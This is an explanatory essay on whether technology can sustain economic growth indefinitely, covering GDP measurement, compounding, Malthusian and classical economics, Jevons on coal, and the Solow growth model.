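# Can technological progress sustain economic growth indefinitely?

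## What indefinite growth would mean

Economic growth is a lasting rise in the value of the goods and services an economy produces. In the world's leading economies, output per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for some 150 years, after millennia in which it hardly grew. Many economists attribute this growth to technological progress and expect further progress to sustain it. Critics reply that 150 years is a short and unusual period, and that finite resources, the laws of physics, the rising cost of discovery or shrinking populations will end growth.

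The two sides of this debate often mean different things by growth. In *How long can we sustain economic growth?*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2024) disputes a favourite line of the broadcaster David Attenborough, that only a madman or an economist could believe in infinite growth in a finite environment. Smith replies that growth often means using fewer resources than before. Attenborough is treating growth as an expansion of physical things, while Smith is treating it as an expansion of value. The strength of Smith's reply depends on what economists count as output and how long "indefinitely" is supposed to be.

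### What GDP counts

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services that an economy produces in a year. Dividing it by the population gives GDP per person, the usual but rough measure of average living standards. Groshen, Moyer and colleagues (2017), writing as senior US statistical officials in *How Government Statistics Adjust for Potential Biases from Quality Change*, stress that GDP is not meant to measure welfare and that it leaves out unpaid housework and free services such as internet searches.

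Statisticians use money values because physical quantities of different things can't be meaningfully added together. The United Nations' *Measuring prices, volumes and productivity*, a draft chapter of the international rulebook for national accounts, gives the example of ten tonnes of coal plus twenty tonnes of sugar. But inflation also raises money values, so statisticians have to separate the part of a rise in spending that reflects higher prices from the part that reflects more or better output. "Real" GDP is GDP with the effect of inflation removed.

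The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) compiles American GDP, and its *Estimating Methods* (2023) uses a simple example to show how it calculates real growth. In year 1, shoppers buy 10 apples at 20 cents and 30 oranges at 10 cents, and spend $5.00. In year 2, they buy 20 apples at 25 cents and 20 oranges at 20 cents, and spend $9.00. Spending has risen by 80 percent. At year 1 prices, the second basket would cost only $6.00, so real growth is 20 percent. At year 2 prices, the first basket would have cost $8.50, so real growth is about 6 percent. Neither year's prices are a better basis for the comparison, so BEA takes the geometric mean of the two growth ratios, which gives real growth of 12.7 percent. It repeats the calculation for each pair of neighbouring years and multiplies the resulting ratios to form a chain.

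The shoppers in this example carry home 40 pieces of fruit in both years. Real output rises by about an eighth because they buy fewer oranges and more apples, which cost more. Growth in real GDP likewise need not be growth in tonnes or joules. Much of modern output has no weight. Of the $19.9 trillion that American consumers spent in 2024, only $6.3 trillion went on goods and the rest went on services, according to BEA's *Updated Summary of NIPA Methodologies* (2025). Services still need buildings, vehicles and electricity. Value and material are therefore different quantities, but the accounting does not show how far one can rise without the other.

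### Better goods and new goods

The fruit example assumes that the quality of an apple stays the same, but most products change. If a computer improved and its price rose, a statistician who ignored the improvement would record the growth as inflation.

The basic remedy, called the matched-model method, is to follow the price of exactly the same item from month to month. It works until the item is no longer sold. Groshen and colleagues report that during 2014, US price collectors could match 73 percent of the items in the consumer price index, while 22 percent were temporarily missing and 5 percent had disappeared permanently. The collectors found a close replacement for about three-fifths of the items that had disappeared. For the others, they had to estimate how much of the price difference reflected quality.

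One way to make that estimate is a hedonic regression, which statistically relates the prices of many models to their characteristics, such as a computer's speed and memory. This gives an implied price for each characteristic, and so an estimate of what a computer with last year's features would cost today. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) reports that the price of a computer with the features of a standard 2005 model fell by three-quarters by 2018. A household that spent $1,000 on a computer in each of those years therefore counts as having bought four times as much computer in 2018, even though the newer machine may well have been lighter.

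New kinds of goods are harder for price indexes to capture. When digital cameras replaced film cameras, a compiler using matched models could add the new product's price to the index only after it had been on sale for two successive periods, so the gain from its arrival went unrecorded. The economist William Nordhaus (1994), in *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, avoided this problem by pricing light itself instead of candles, lamps and bulbs. According to his figures, as reported in Human Progress' *Lighting Costs Near Nothing Now*, 1,000 lumen-hours of light cost about 5.4 hours of work in 1800 and less than half a second in 1992. He concluded that conventional price indexes had understated the growth in the output of light since the early nineteenth century by a factor of 900 to 1,600.

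Lighting is an extreme case, so that factor does not apply to the whole economy. Groshen and colleagues estimate that unmeasured quality change and new goods caused official figures to understate US GDP growth by about 0.4 percentage points a year between 2000 and 2015. That is small in any one year, but over a century, annual growth of 2.4 percent multiplies output almost 11 times, compared with about 7 times at 2 percent.

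The choice of price index matters most where products improve fastest, as AI services do now. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compares two indexes for the same market from January 2025 to July 2026. A matched-model index shows prices falling by about 7 percent a year. A hedonic index, which uses test scores to measure quality, shows them falling by about 40 percent a year, with a margin of error from roughly 10 to 59 percent. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) uses an index that falls by 94 percent a year because it follows the cheapest model at each level of test performance. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that US spending on AI computing grew by over 140 percent a year in 2024 and 2025, and quality-adjusted AI output by over 2,000 percent a year. Both studies rely on test scores as a proxy for usefulness, and the gap between their results suggests how uncertain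 measures of real growth are in such a sector.

### Compounding

Growth by a constant percentage each year is exponential because each year's gain adds to the base for the next. After *t* years at a yearly rate *g*, output is (1 + *g*)^*t* times its starting level. At 2 percent a year, output doubles in 35 years and multiplies about 7 times in a century and about 400 million times in a thousand years. At 1 percent, it multiplies about 21,000 times in a thousand years, so over long periods small differences in the rate lead to very different levels of output.

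In *This Can't Go On*, the essayist Holden Karnofsky calculates that after 8,200 years of 2 percent annual growth, the economy would be about 3×10^70 times its present size, and the galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms.

It is unclear what such a multiple would measure. A chained index compares each year only with its neighbours, and people a thousand years apart might have no product in common. Karnofsky explains in a follow-up, *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, that he means "really real" growth, in which people get 2 percent more each year of whatever makes output valuable. On that reading, someone must be getting 400 million times as much value after a millennium. A statistician's index could in principle rise by the same factor without such an increase in value, if the yearly changes it recorded no longer matched anything people would recognise as a gain.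 Someone who finds the multiple absurd can therefore conclude either that growth must stop or that the index would by then no longer measure much.

### Technology and substitution

Economists measure the contribution of technology with total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of capital and labour. A common way of writing it is

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, software), L is labour, and α is the weight on capital, often about one third. A is TFP. Suppose that in one year capital grows by 3 percent and labour by 1 percent. Combined inputs then grow by about 1.7 percent. If output grows by 3 percent, the remaining 1.3 percent is TFP growth.

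Air travel is an everyday example. A modern jetliner looks much like the Boeing 707 of 1957 and flies only slightly faster, but it burns less than a third as much fuel per passenger-mile thanks to new engines, better aerodynamics and lighter materials, as Macmillan's textbook chapter *Is World Growth Sustainable?* explains. An airline's contribution to GDP is the value of its output minus the cost of the fuel and other supplies it buys. If it carries the same passengers with the same crew and number of planes on a third of the fuel, it contributes more to GDP with the same labour and capital.

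Economists measure TFP indirectly, as the growth left over after they account for inputs, so it also reflects better management, shifts of workers into more productive firms, and measurement errors, including the problems with new goods described above.

The elasticity of substitution measures how readily one input can replace another. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs used in production when their relative price changes by 1 percent and output stays the same. After oil prices jumped in the 1970s, American drivers turned to smaller, more efficient cars and industry worked to cut its energy bills. In effect, they replaced some fuel with engineering, but they couldn't replace all of it because even an efficient car needs energy to run.

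For long-run growth the critical value is one. Take an economy that uses capital and a natural resource, with equal weights, and in which both start at 1 and so does output. Now let capital grow while the resource and the technology stay fixed. With the standard formula for a constant elasticity, output becomes:

| Elasticity of substitution | Capital × 10 | Capital × 1,000 | Ceiling on output |
|---|---|---|---|
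| 0.5 | 1.8 | just under 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | none |

If the elasticity of substitution is below one, the scarce input sets a ceiling on output, and adding more of the other inputs brings the economy closer to that ceiling but never past it. Only technology that makes each unit of the scarce input go further, as the jet engines did with fuel, can raise the ceiling. But economists estimate elasticities from modest changes in prices and quantities, and an elasticity that held while fuel use fell by a third may not hold when it has to fall by 99 percent.

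### How long, how fast, and for whom

In *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist*, a dialogue from physicist Tom Murphy's blog Do the Math, the physicist claims that economic growth cannot continue indefinitely. The economist is startled, then concedes that nothing lasts forever, since even the sun will burn out. The physicist has physical limits to the economy in mind, while the economist is thinking in billions of years. They could agree that growth must eventually end and still disagree about growth on any timescale that matters to people alive today.

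The most modest claim is that growth can continue for another century or two. At 2 percent a year, output would grow about 52-fold in two centuries. The historical record of growth is roughly as long as this projection, so past growth rates, trends in research, population forecasts and surveys of resources are all useful evidence. The Macmillan textbook divides the resource question among professions: geologists estimate how much is left, engineers look for alternatives, and economists study whether an economy can keep growing when something is scarce. All this evidence concerns what technology could sustain. A nuclear war might end growth within the century, but that would not show that inventors had run out of improvements.

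Growth over thousands of years is harder to judge from the historical record, which covers only a small fraction of that time. Curves that fit the past about equally well, including additive growth (a constant amount each year) and hyperbolic growth (a percentage rate that keeps rising), predict very different futures. The relevant evidence comes mainly from physics, along with arguments about how much value people could get from a given amount of matter and energy. Karnofsky grants that his arithmetic does not prove 2 percent growth impossible over such a span, but he argues that a trend only a couple of hundred years old gives little reason to expect another 10,000 years of it.

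No record of past growth, however long, could confirm that growth will never end. Economists can build models in which it never does, but the dispute is then about the models' assumptions, such as that useful ideas never run out. Physical limits could rule out indefinite growth only if each unit of value needs some minimum of matter or energy, an assumption that does not follow from physics.

The rate of growth matters as much as how long it lasts. An economy that starts at 100 and adds 2 every year grows forever, but after a thousand years it is only 21 times its original size and its growth rate has fallen below 0.1 percent. Growth can even continue forever beneath a fixed ceiling. If output grows by 2 percent this year, and each later year's rate is 99 percent of the previous year's (1.98 percent, then about 1.96, and so on), output rises every year but never exceeds about 7.3 times today's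 level. A ceiling on output would therefore rule out perpetual growth at a constant percentage rate, but not perpetual growth at a positive but declining rate. Similarly, a measured slowdown is evidence against constant percentage growth, but it doesn't show that growth will end.

Finally, total output and output per person can grow at different rates. Physical limits apply to total output, while most economists who defend continued growth are thinking of living standards. If output per person rises by 2 percent a year and the population shrinks by 1 percent, total output grows by only about 1 percent. A falling population can ease the pressure on physical limits in this way for a few generations, but not for a millennium. If total output stayed constant while output per person grew by 2 percent a year, a world of 8 billion people would shrink to about twenty people after a thousand years.

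## Before 1870: stagnation, first growth and the expectation that it would stop

An English building labourer's wage bought roughly as much in about 1630 as in 1300, and England had roughly as many people. Between those dates, Europeans had acquired printing presses, blast furnaces and ocean-going ships. To explain why such improvements did not raise living standards, most economists still start from the answer Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman and economist, gave in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798).

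### The Malthusian mechanism

Suppose farmers adopt a better technique and the same land and labour yield 10 percent more. Incomes rise by 10 percent. People who eat better marry earlier and lose fewer children, so the population grows, but the land does not. Each additional worker has less land to work with and adds less to the harvest than the one before. Income per person falls until births and deaths balance again. The country ends up with more people, a larger total output and the same standard of living as before.

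A simple production function captures this:

Y = A × Z^θ × L^(1−θ)

If land, Z, replaces capital in the earlier formula for TFP, output per worker is A × (Z/L)^θ, where θ is the weight on land. If θ is 0.7, a 10 percent rise in A can support a population about 15 percent larger at the same output per worker, because the resulting 13 percent fall in land per person cancels the gain from the better technique.

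Malthus described two ways income governs population. "Preventive checks", such as late marriage and contraception, lower the birth rate. "Positive checks", such as disease, war and extreme poverty, raise the death rate. People need not live on the edge of starvation under this theory. A society that marries late can stay fairly comfortable permanently, but a better plough will raise its living standards only temporarily.

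### When productivity began to grow in England

The mechanism also makes wages a poor guide to technology. Plagues, above all the Black Death of 1348, halved England's population between 1300 and 1450. Real wages rose steeply because each survivor had more land, and they would have risen even if farming had not improved. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) separates the effects of population and technology on wages from 1250 to 1870, using the real wages of unskilled building workers and population estimates for each decade.

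They start with a graph of English wages against population. From 1250 to 1300 the population grew and wages fell. From 1300 to 1450 the population shrank and wages rose. Then the population grew and wages fell again, and by 1630 both were almost exactly back at their 1300 levels. If productivity had risen in the meantime, the same number of workers would have earned more in 1630 than in 1300. During the seventeenth century, wages became higher than before for a given population.

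To turn this into growth rates, Bouscasse and colleagues need to know how much a change in population alone moves wages. The Black Death is a natural experiment because it killed people for reasons unrelated to the state of English farming. They compare the 1340s with the 1360s, skipping the 1350s because a 1351 law was meant to hold wages at their pre-plague level. Each 1 percent fall in population raised wages by about 0.7 percent. They remove this effect from wages in all the other decades and treat the lasting part of what remains as productivity.

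Fuller versions of the model add capital and let population respond to income. The preferred version also allows the weight on land to change after 1760. The table gives average productivity growth in percent per decade.

| Version of the model | Before 1600 | 1600 to about 1800 | After 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0 | 4 | 19 |
| Capital added | 0 | 3 | 16 |
| Capital added, weight on land can change | 0 | 2 | 5 |

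In all three versions, productivity starts to grow around 1600, but their estimates for the Industrial Revolution differ greatly. England's population rose from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860, yet real wages went up. If production had still depended as much on land, only very fast productivity growth could have prevented a collapse in wages. But coal-burning steam engines were taking over work from draught animals and people, who needed land for their food. In the preferred version, the weight on land falls from 0.54 to 0.29 between 1760 and 1860. Much of the productivity growth in the simpler versions is this declining dependence on land. Since the steam engine was itself an invention, whether to call this change productivity growth depends, as Bouscasse and colleagues acknowledge, on how detailed the model is.

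Even the preferred figures have sizeable margins of error, from 1 to 4 percent per decade for the middle period and from 3 to 8 percent for the last. The method assumes that employers paid workers what they added to output. If employers gradually lost the power to underpay, the change would look like productivity growth. The estimate also includes gains from trade, colonial exploitation and better institutions.

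In the preferred version, this growth was only 5 percent per decade, or about half a percent a year, which is a quarter of the modern growth rate of output per person. The comparison is loose because output per person also rises when workers have more capital.

### How little anyone knows about world output before 1800

Economic historians still disagree about how much England's economy grew before 1870, even though its records are among the best of any pre-industrial country. In Gregory Clark's series, productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that it was 96 percent higher in 1850 than in 1500, and Robert Allen's figures for agriculture alone show a rise of 162 percent. Stephen Broadberry and colleagues estimate GDP per person directly and find slow but steady growth from 1270 onwards, with no long period of stagnation.

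Most of the world has no comparable series of wages or output. Compilers of world GDP therefore multiply a rough estimate of population by an assumed income per person. Angus Maddison, whose figures many later writers have used, assumed about $400 a year, in 1990 prices, for societies near subsistence and more where he saw signs of greater wealth. The economist Michael Kremer worked from population alone. If the Malthusian mechanism holds, a growing population is evidence of improving technology, since otherwise the extra people could not have fed themselves. World population grew by about 0.6 percent per decade between 1200 and 1500, and Bouscasse and colleagues calculate that this implies productivity growth of about 0.4 percent per decade. They cannot distinguish so low a rate from zero with their English data, although it would add up to about 15 percent over 350 years.

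Both procedures build in stagnation, or something close to it, so a chart of world GDP per person that stays flat for a thousand years is weak evidence that incomes were flat in any particular century. The broad contrast with the period since 1800 still holds, because even two earlier centuries of growth at modern rates would have had to start from a fiftieth of what Europeans had in 1800, which is too little to live on.

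### Bursts of growth that ended

Although that average was flat, some societies grew rich by the standards of their time. Historians call these episodes "efflorescences". China under the Song dynasty (960 to 1279) had paper money, printed books, a large iron industry and some of the world's biggest cities. The Dutch Republic of the seventeenth century dominated European shipping and used windmills and peat on a large scale, and its people were probably the richest in Europe. Ancient Greece and Rome are other examples. Steinsson, in an essay on the English study, writes that such periods lasted a few hundred years before petering out, and that living standards then fell back to where they had been. Dutch growth also stalled, but the country remained rich.

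Some historians have used these episodes as evidence against Malthus. Bouscasse and colleagues reply that the mechanism he described was real but very slow. In their estimates, doubling income raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade, so wages took more than a century to fall halfway back to their normal level after a plague. If productivity grows by 3 percent per decade, wages in their model eventually double and stay doubled as long as productivity keeps growing at that rate. When that growth stops, wages gradually fall again over several centuries.

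A society could thus prosper for generations without escaping the Malthusian mechanism, and its members could not have known from their own experience whether they had escaped. That gives some support to people who distrust a 150-year record of growth. In the same model, constant productivity growth does not produce constant wage growth, because higher wages speed up population growth until it offsets each new improvement. If land had stayed as unimportant as it had become by 1860 and productivity had grown by 6 percent per decade, wages would have risen about 19-fold and then levelled off. A change in behaviour removed that ceiling. From the late nineteenth century, higher incomes went with fewer births.

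### Why growth persisted this time

By Bouscasse and colleagues' dates, productivity had been rising for most of a century before England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. This casts doubt on a well-known explanation by Douglass North and Barry Weingast, who argued that the revolution laid the foundation for growth by shifting power from the Crown to Parliament, which made property secure. Developments closer to 1600 may explain why growth started. They include the spread of printing and literacy, the Crown's seizure and sale of monastic land, and the expansion of trade, which helped London grow from 55,000 people in 1520 to 475,000 in 1670. It is a separate question why growth then continued, when earlier growth had always died out.

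The economic historian Joel Mokyr thinks the answer lies in knowledge. He argues that innovations can follow one another in a self-generating process only if people know why things work as well as that they work, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2025), which awarded him half of that year's Nobel prize in economics. Smiths, for example, had made steel for more than two thousand years before French chemists showed in 1786 that its carbon content distinguished it from iron. Until then, someone who wanted better steel could only vary the recipe and see what happened. Once people had an explanation, they could work out which changes were worth trying, and each success could suggest the next. Mokyr adds that a society must be open to change, because new methods hurt people who live by the old ones, and those people may try to block them. He traces this openness to a culture in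 which people came to believe they could improve their condition through science and reason.

In Mokyr's explanation, growth has no built-in end because each discovery makes others easier to find, though it could still stop if established interests regained the power to obstruct innovation. This explanation fits the persistence of growth after 1800 better than its beginning. English productivity was growing long before science had much to offer industry, and the makers of the first cotton-spinning machines needed mechanical skill more than theory.

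A rival explanation stresses resources. Before coal, an economy got most of its energy from land, as food for workers, fodder for animals and wood for fires. The historian Tony Wrigley's figures for England and Wales, in petajoules, show how completely that changed:

| Energy source | 1560 | 1700 | 1800 | 1850 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 7 | 84 | 409 | 1,689 |
| Everything else | 58 | 85 | 108 | 146 |

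Without coal, England in 1850 would have had to get more than eleven times as much energy from its fields, forests, wind and water. Allen argues that coal also determined what people invented. British wages were high and British coal was cheap, so a machine that saved labour by burning fuel paid for itself in Britain but might have lost money elsewhere. Kenneth Pomeranz, in *The Great Divergence* (2000), also points to the colonies. American plantations, many of them using slave labour, supplied cotton and sugar that would otherwise have required European land.

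Coal explains better than science why the Industrial Revolution happened in Britain, and the falling weight on land suggests that coal accounts for much of the acceleration after 1760. But Britain had always had coal, and inventors had to build the engines that drained the mines and turned heat into motion. Steam also cannot explain growth that began in 1600, although burning coal for heat may have contributed, since coal use rose twelvefold between 1560 and 1700.

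Which of these accounts is right affects whether growth can continue. If growth came from a new way of finding things out, it can in principle go on for as long as there are useful things to find. If it came from a stock of fossil fuel and a continent's worth of extra land, it was a one-time gain, and anyone who expects growth to continue has to show what would replace those resources.

### The classical economists and the stationary state

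The economists who lived through these changes did not think they were seeing the start of permanent growth, and they had some reason for this at the time. Between 1730 and 1800, real wages in England fell slightly even though productivity was rising, because population growth absorbed the gains.

Adam Smith, in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), held that a country could eventually acquire all the riches that its soil, climate and situation allowed, and that wages and profits would then both be low. He thought China might have reached this condition long before. He described growth as cheerful, but wrote that "the stationary is dull; the declining melancholy". Jevons later used these words as his motto in *The Coal Question*.

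Malthus put this expectation into numbers. He argued that an unchecked population doubles every 25 years, while food production could at best rise by its starting amount over the same period. In the terms of the previous section, population grows exponentially and food additively. After 200 years there would be 256 times as many people but only nine times as much food. Since that much food could not support so many people, he concluded that checks on population must hold it down long before then.

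David Ricardo, a stockbroker turned economist, worked out what this would do to investment in *On Profits*, a chapter of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817). In his example, ten men grow 180 quarters of wheat on good land (a quarter is eight bushels, a little over 200 kilograms). At £4 a quarter, the harvest sells for £720. As the population grows, farmers have to use worse land, where ten men produce 170 quarters, then 160, and so on. Ricardo held that the price of wheat depends on the labour needed to grow it on the worst land in use, so the price rises just enough that ten men's harvest on that land still sells for £720.

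That £720 has to cover both wages and profits. Each worker needs three quarters of wheat a year and £12 worth of other goods, so when the price of wheat rises, wages rise and profits fall. Farmers on the better land gain nothing, because the landlord can charge them the whole value of their extra harvest as rent.

| Harvest on the worst land in use (quarters) | Price per quarter | Wages of ten men | Profit | Rent on the best land |
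|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | £4.00 | £240 | £480 | £0 |
| 170 | £4.23 | £247 | £473 | £42 |
| 160 | £4.50 | £255 | £465 | £90 |
| 150 | £4.80 | £264 | £456 | £144 |
| 140 | £5.14 | £274 | £446 | £206 |
| 36 | £20.00 | £720 | £0 | £2,880 |

On a capital of £3,000, the farmer's return falls from 16 percent in the first row to just under 15 percent in the fifth. In the last row it is zero, and the landlord takes four-fifths of the best land's harvest. Ricardo did not expect profits to fall that far, because people invest to make a profit and would stop adding to their capital well before profits vanished. Demand for labour would then stop growing, and so would the population.

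Ricardo said that he had picked his numbers at random to illustrate a principle. He also knew that better machinery and discoveries in agriculture checked the fall in profits "at repeated intervals". But he treated these improvements as interruptions to a downward tendency without showing that the tendency must be the stronger force, and over the following decades it was not. Britain's population kept growing, and the country bought more and more of its food abroad. In Bouscasse and colleagues' data, land rents rose only modestly after 1760 while labour and capital grew very rapidly. They infer from this that land was becoming less important in production, whereas in Ricardo's table the landlord's share climbs without limit.

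By the middle of the nineteenth century, the stationary state had become a standard part of economics. John Stuart Mill devoted a chapter to it in *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848), which he opened by asking where industrial progress was ultimately taking society. He agreed with his predecessors that growth of wealth and population must end, but he did not think this was bad. He thought that in a country already rich, better distribution mattered more than further production, and that people who no longer had to struggle to get ahead could devote themselves to the art of living. He also expected inventions to continue and to shorten working hours. Mill thus distinguished the end of output growth from the end of technological progress, which the modern debate often treats as the same thing.

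### Jevons and the coal question

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons moved the argument from land to coal. He reasoned that Britain had escaped the limits of its soil by drawing on a stock of fuel that it could not renew. Official records of coal output went back only to 1854. To avoid distortion by the trade cycle, Jevons compared two boom years, 1854 and 1861, and found growth of 3.7 percent a year, which he rounded down to 3.5 percent. Starting from 83.6 million tons in 1861, he calculated that if growth continued at that rate, Britain would need 467 million tons a year by 1911 and 2,607 million by 1961.

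Jevons calculated that Britain would use about 100 billion tons of coal from 1861 to 1970 if consumption kept growing at the same rate. The geologist Edward Hull had estimated that the country had 83 billion tons available down to 4,000 feet, 1,500 feet below the deepest mine then working. Doubling that stock would have added only about 20 years of supply at that growth rate, so Jevons attached little importance to its exact size.

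Britain burned 190 million tons of coal in 1961, according to figures the Minister of Power gave Parliament (Hansard, 1962). That is about a fourteenth of the number in Jevons's table. His series includes exports, but they make little difference to a gap of this size. Even including oil and all other energy sources, the total was only 264 million tons in coal equivalent.

Jevons set out the larger figure to show that Britain could never reach it, not to predict it. The economist A. W. Flux, who edited the 1906 edition of Jevons, complained that two Royal Commissions had misread the table as a failed prediction. Jevons actually concluded that growth in coal use must slow noticeably within a century, that fuel would become dearer as mines went deeper, and that Britain's industrial lead would suffer. He thought the mines would never be emptied, because the last coal would cost too much to dig.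 He did roughly forecast that consumption would probably be three or four times higher in half a century. *The death of UK coal in five charts* (Our World in Data, 2019) shows that British output peaked in 1913 at 292 million tonnes, a little over three times its level when he was writing.

So Jevons was right that the growth of coal use could not last, and nearly right about how far it would go, but he was wrong about what would follow. He considered possible substitutes for coal at length and rejected them. Monthly Review's *Capitalism and the Curse of Energy Efficiency* says his chief mistake was to equate the energy that industry needs with coal, and so fail to foresee what oil and hydroelectric power would become. Between 1957 and 1961, British coal use fell by 8 percent while oil use almost doubled and total energy use rose. British living standards, which on his reasoning should have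 suffered, were far higher than in 1865 and still improving.

He was just as confident that Britain would not come to rely on imported coal. He calculated that bringing it from America would take some 1,200 ships the size of the *Great Eastern*, the largest vessel of his day, and called the idea a commercial absurdity. Since 2001 Britain has imported more coal than it has mined. This suggests that British coal did become expensive compared with the alternatives, much as Jevons expected, but by then the country hardly needed it. According to *Solid Fuels and Derived Gases* (2026), in the British government's energy digest, DUKES, total demand was under 1 million tonnes in 2025, and none was used to generate electricity. The digest puts the coal that could still be mined economically in Great Britain at about 3.8 billion tonnes, enough for some 4,000 years at that rate.

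Flux pointed out that coal use had grown by 3.5 percent a year while steam engines were spreading through industry and transport, and that less growth was needed once they were in place. He put the rate for the previous 30 years at about 2 percent and, using Jevons's method, calculated that average output would pass 300 million tons a year in the decade to 1924 and 560 million in the decade to 1954. Like Jevons, Flux meant to show that such growth could not continue for long, but British output never reached even 300 million tons a year.

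Jevons saw the danger in projecting growth on the assumption that the causes of a past trend will persist, but he projected scarcity on the assumption that people will go on needing the same things. His mistake does not show whether later resources will become scarce. Britain replaced coal largely with oil and gas, which are also finite, and its total fuel use in 1961 was still about three times its coal output of a century earlier.

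## 1870 to 1957: steady growth and technology as its source

The stationary state that Smith, Ricardo and Mill expected did not arrive. In 1870, the average American produced about $3,000 worth of goods and services a year, at 2009 prices. By 2014 the figure was more than $50,000, nearly 17 times as much, according to Charles Jones's *The Facts of Economic Growth* (2015). In the middle of that period, economists developed a theory of where such growth comes from and a way to measure its sources, and both pointed to technology.

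### The 2 percent line

Economists usually plot this series on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling takes up the same height, so growth at a constant rate appears as a straight line. US GDP per person since 1870 has stayed close to a line that rises by 2 percent a year. A line fitted in 1929 to the previous fifty years and extended to 1987 would have missed the true figure by only about 5 percent.

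The Great Depression is the largest departure from the trend of 2 percent growth. Output per person collapsed after 1929, but by 1939 the economy was already passing its previous peak. War production then pushed output far above the trend, and after demobilisation it fell back and continued growing at about the old rate. The economy had made up the ground lost in the Depression, rather than resuming 2 percent growth from a lower starting point. A permanent loss of ten years' growth would have left Americans almost a fifth poorer ever since.

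The line is less straight than it looks. Jones gives these average growth rates:

| Period | Growth in US GDP per person (percent a year) |
|---|---|
| 1870–1929 | 1.76 |
| 1929–2007 | 2.23 |
| 1950–1973 | 2.50 |
| 1973–1995 | 1.82 |
| 1995–2007 | 2.13 |

Over the 144 years to 2014, output per person would have grown about 12-fold at the first rate and about 24-fold at the second. Such differences are hard to see on a chart scaled to fit a 17-fold increase.

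The average also depends on the starting date. It is 1.95 percent a year from 1870 but 1.76 percent from 1800, according to the blog Nintil. The economist Moses Abramovitz (1956) explains in *Resource and Output Trends in the United States Since 1870* that 1870 is simply where fairly reliable figures begin. American industrialisation was well under way by then, and the share of workers in farming had fallen from 71 percent in 1820 to about 54 percent.

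### Why saving alone cannot sustain growth

One obvious explanation for growth is that people save part of their income and invest it in machines, which raise income and allow more saving. The leading growth model of the early 1950s, by Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar, assumed that a unit of output always needs the same amounts of capital and labour. In this model, the economy grows steadily only if saving happens to expand the capital stock exactly as fast as the workforce grows. Otherwise, unemployment or idle capacity keeps rising.

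The American economist Robert Solow, in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956), replaced that assumption with a model in which firms can use more or less capital per worker, depending on the costs of capital and labor. The Australian economist Trevor Swan published the essentials of the same model that year. Solow later reminded an audience of this, according to *Trevor Swan and the Neoclassical Growth Model* (Dimand and Spencer, 2009).

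Solow assumes that people save a constant share of output, *s*, and that the workforce grows at a constant rate, *n*. Doubling both capital and labour doubles output. Adding capital alone raises output by less and less. In the example of the progress writer Jason Crawford, in *It's far too early to call "peak ideas"*, a worker with ten machine tools is not ten times as productive, because he can use only one at a time. One equation then governs the economy:

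change in capital per worker = *s* × output per worker − *n* × capital per worker

The first term is new investment. The second is the investment needed to give additional workers as much capital as existing ones have. Solow measures output after replacing worn-out machines, but wear can instead go into the second term, where it acts like workforce growth.

Suppose the workforce is constant, people save 20 percent of output, and 5 percent of the capital wears out each year. Capital has a weight of one third, so output per worker is the cube root of capital per worker. Output per worker and capital per worker both start at 1.

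| Year | Capital per worker | Output per worker | New investment | Capital wearing out | Output growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 4.8% |
| 10 | 2.5 | 1.36 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 1.9% |
| 25 | 4.4 | 1.64 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.8% |
| 50 | 6.4 | 1.86 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 7.7 | 1.97 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.04% |
| Limit | 8.0 | 2.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |

At first, investment is four times what wears out, and output grows rapidly. But wear rises in proportion to capital while output rises much more slowly, so the economy eventually reaches a steady state, in which all new investment goes to replacing old machines. If people then double their saving rate to 40 percent, growth resumes for a while, until output per worker levels off at 2.83. Even if they invested everything they produced, output per worker could never exceed about 4.5.

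Better technology changes this because it raises the output from any given amount of capital. In the example, a single 10 percent rise in TFP raises output per worker by 10 percent at once and eventually by about 15 percent, since people save part of the extra income and build more machines. Growth then stops again unless technology keeps improving. If TFP rises at a constant rate *g*, output per worker eventually grows at *g*/(1 − α), where α is the weight on capital. With a weight of one third, TFP growth of 1.3 percent a year produces growth in output per worker of about 2 percent a year.

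The model also explains why a country can recover from a depression or a war. An economy with less capital than its technology warrants gets a high return on new investment and grows unusually fast until it catches up. It has no similar way to recover lost technical progress. The United States returned to its old trend line, which suggests that technology kept improving through the 1930s even while factories stood idle.

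Solow said that these conclusions depend on his assumptions. He left out land and other scarce resources, and noted that including them would make the model "more Ricardian". Technology would then have to offset the shrinking amount of land per worker before it could raise incomes.

He also analysed a case in which saving alone sustains growth. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is two, machines can produce something without any workers. If such an economy saves enough, it never reaches a steady state, and income per person rises without limit even without technological progress. The usual result, that growth from accumulating capital eventually stops, therefore assumes that machines can't produce anything without workers.

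### Measuring technology's share

If the model's assumptions hold, lasting growth must come from technology. Growth accounting measures how much technology has actually contributed by calculating TFP growth, which economists also call "the residual".

Abramovitz made such a calculation for the United States, comparing 1869–78 with 1944–53. Output grew about 13-fold and the population more than tripled, so output per person roughly quadrupled, growing 1.9 percent a year. Hours of work per person fell by 6 percent, because shorter working hours outweighed a rise in the share of people working. Capital per person nearly tripled.

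Abramovitz combined the two inputs by giving labour three times the weight of capital, roughly the ratio of their incomes. With the 1870s as the base period, inputs per person rose by 44 percent. With the 1920s as the base, when capital was cheaper relative to labour, they rose by only 14 percent. Output per person quadrupled, so productivity must have risen by about 175 percent in the first case and 250 percent in the second. In both cases, most of the growth came from higher output per unit of input.

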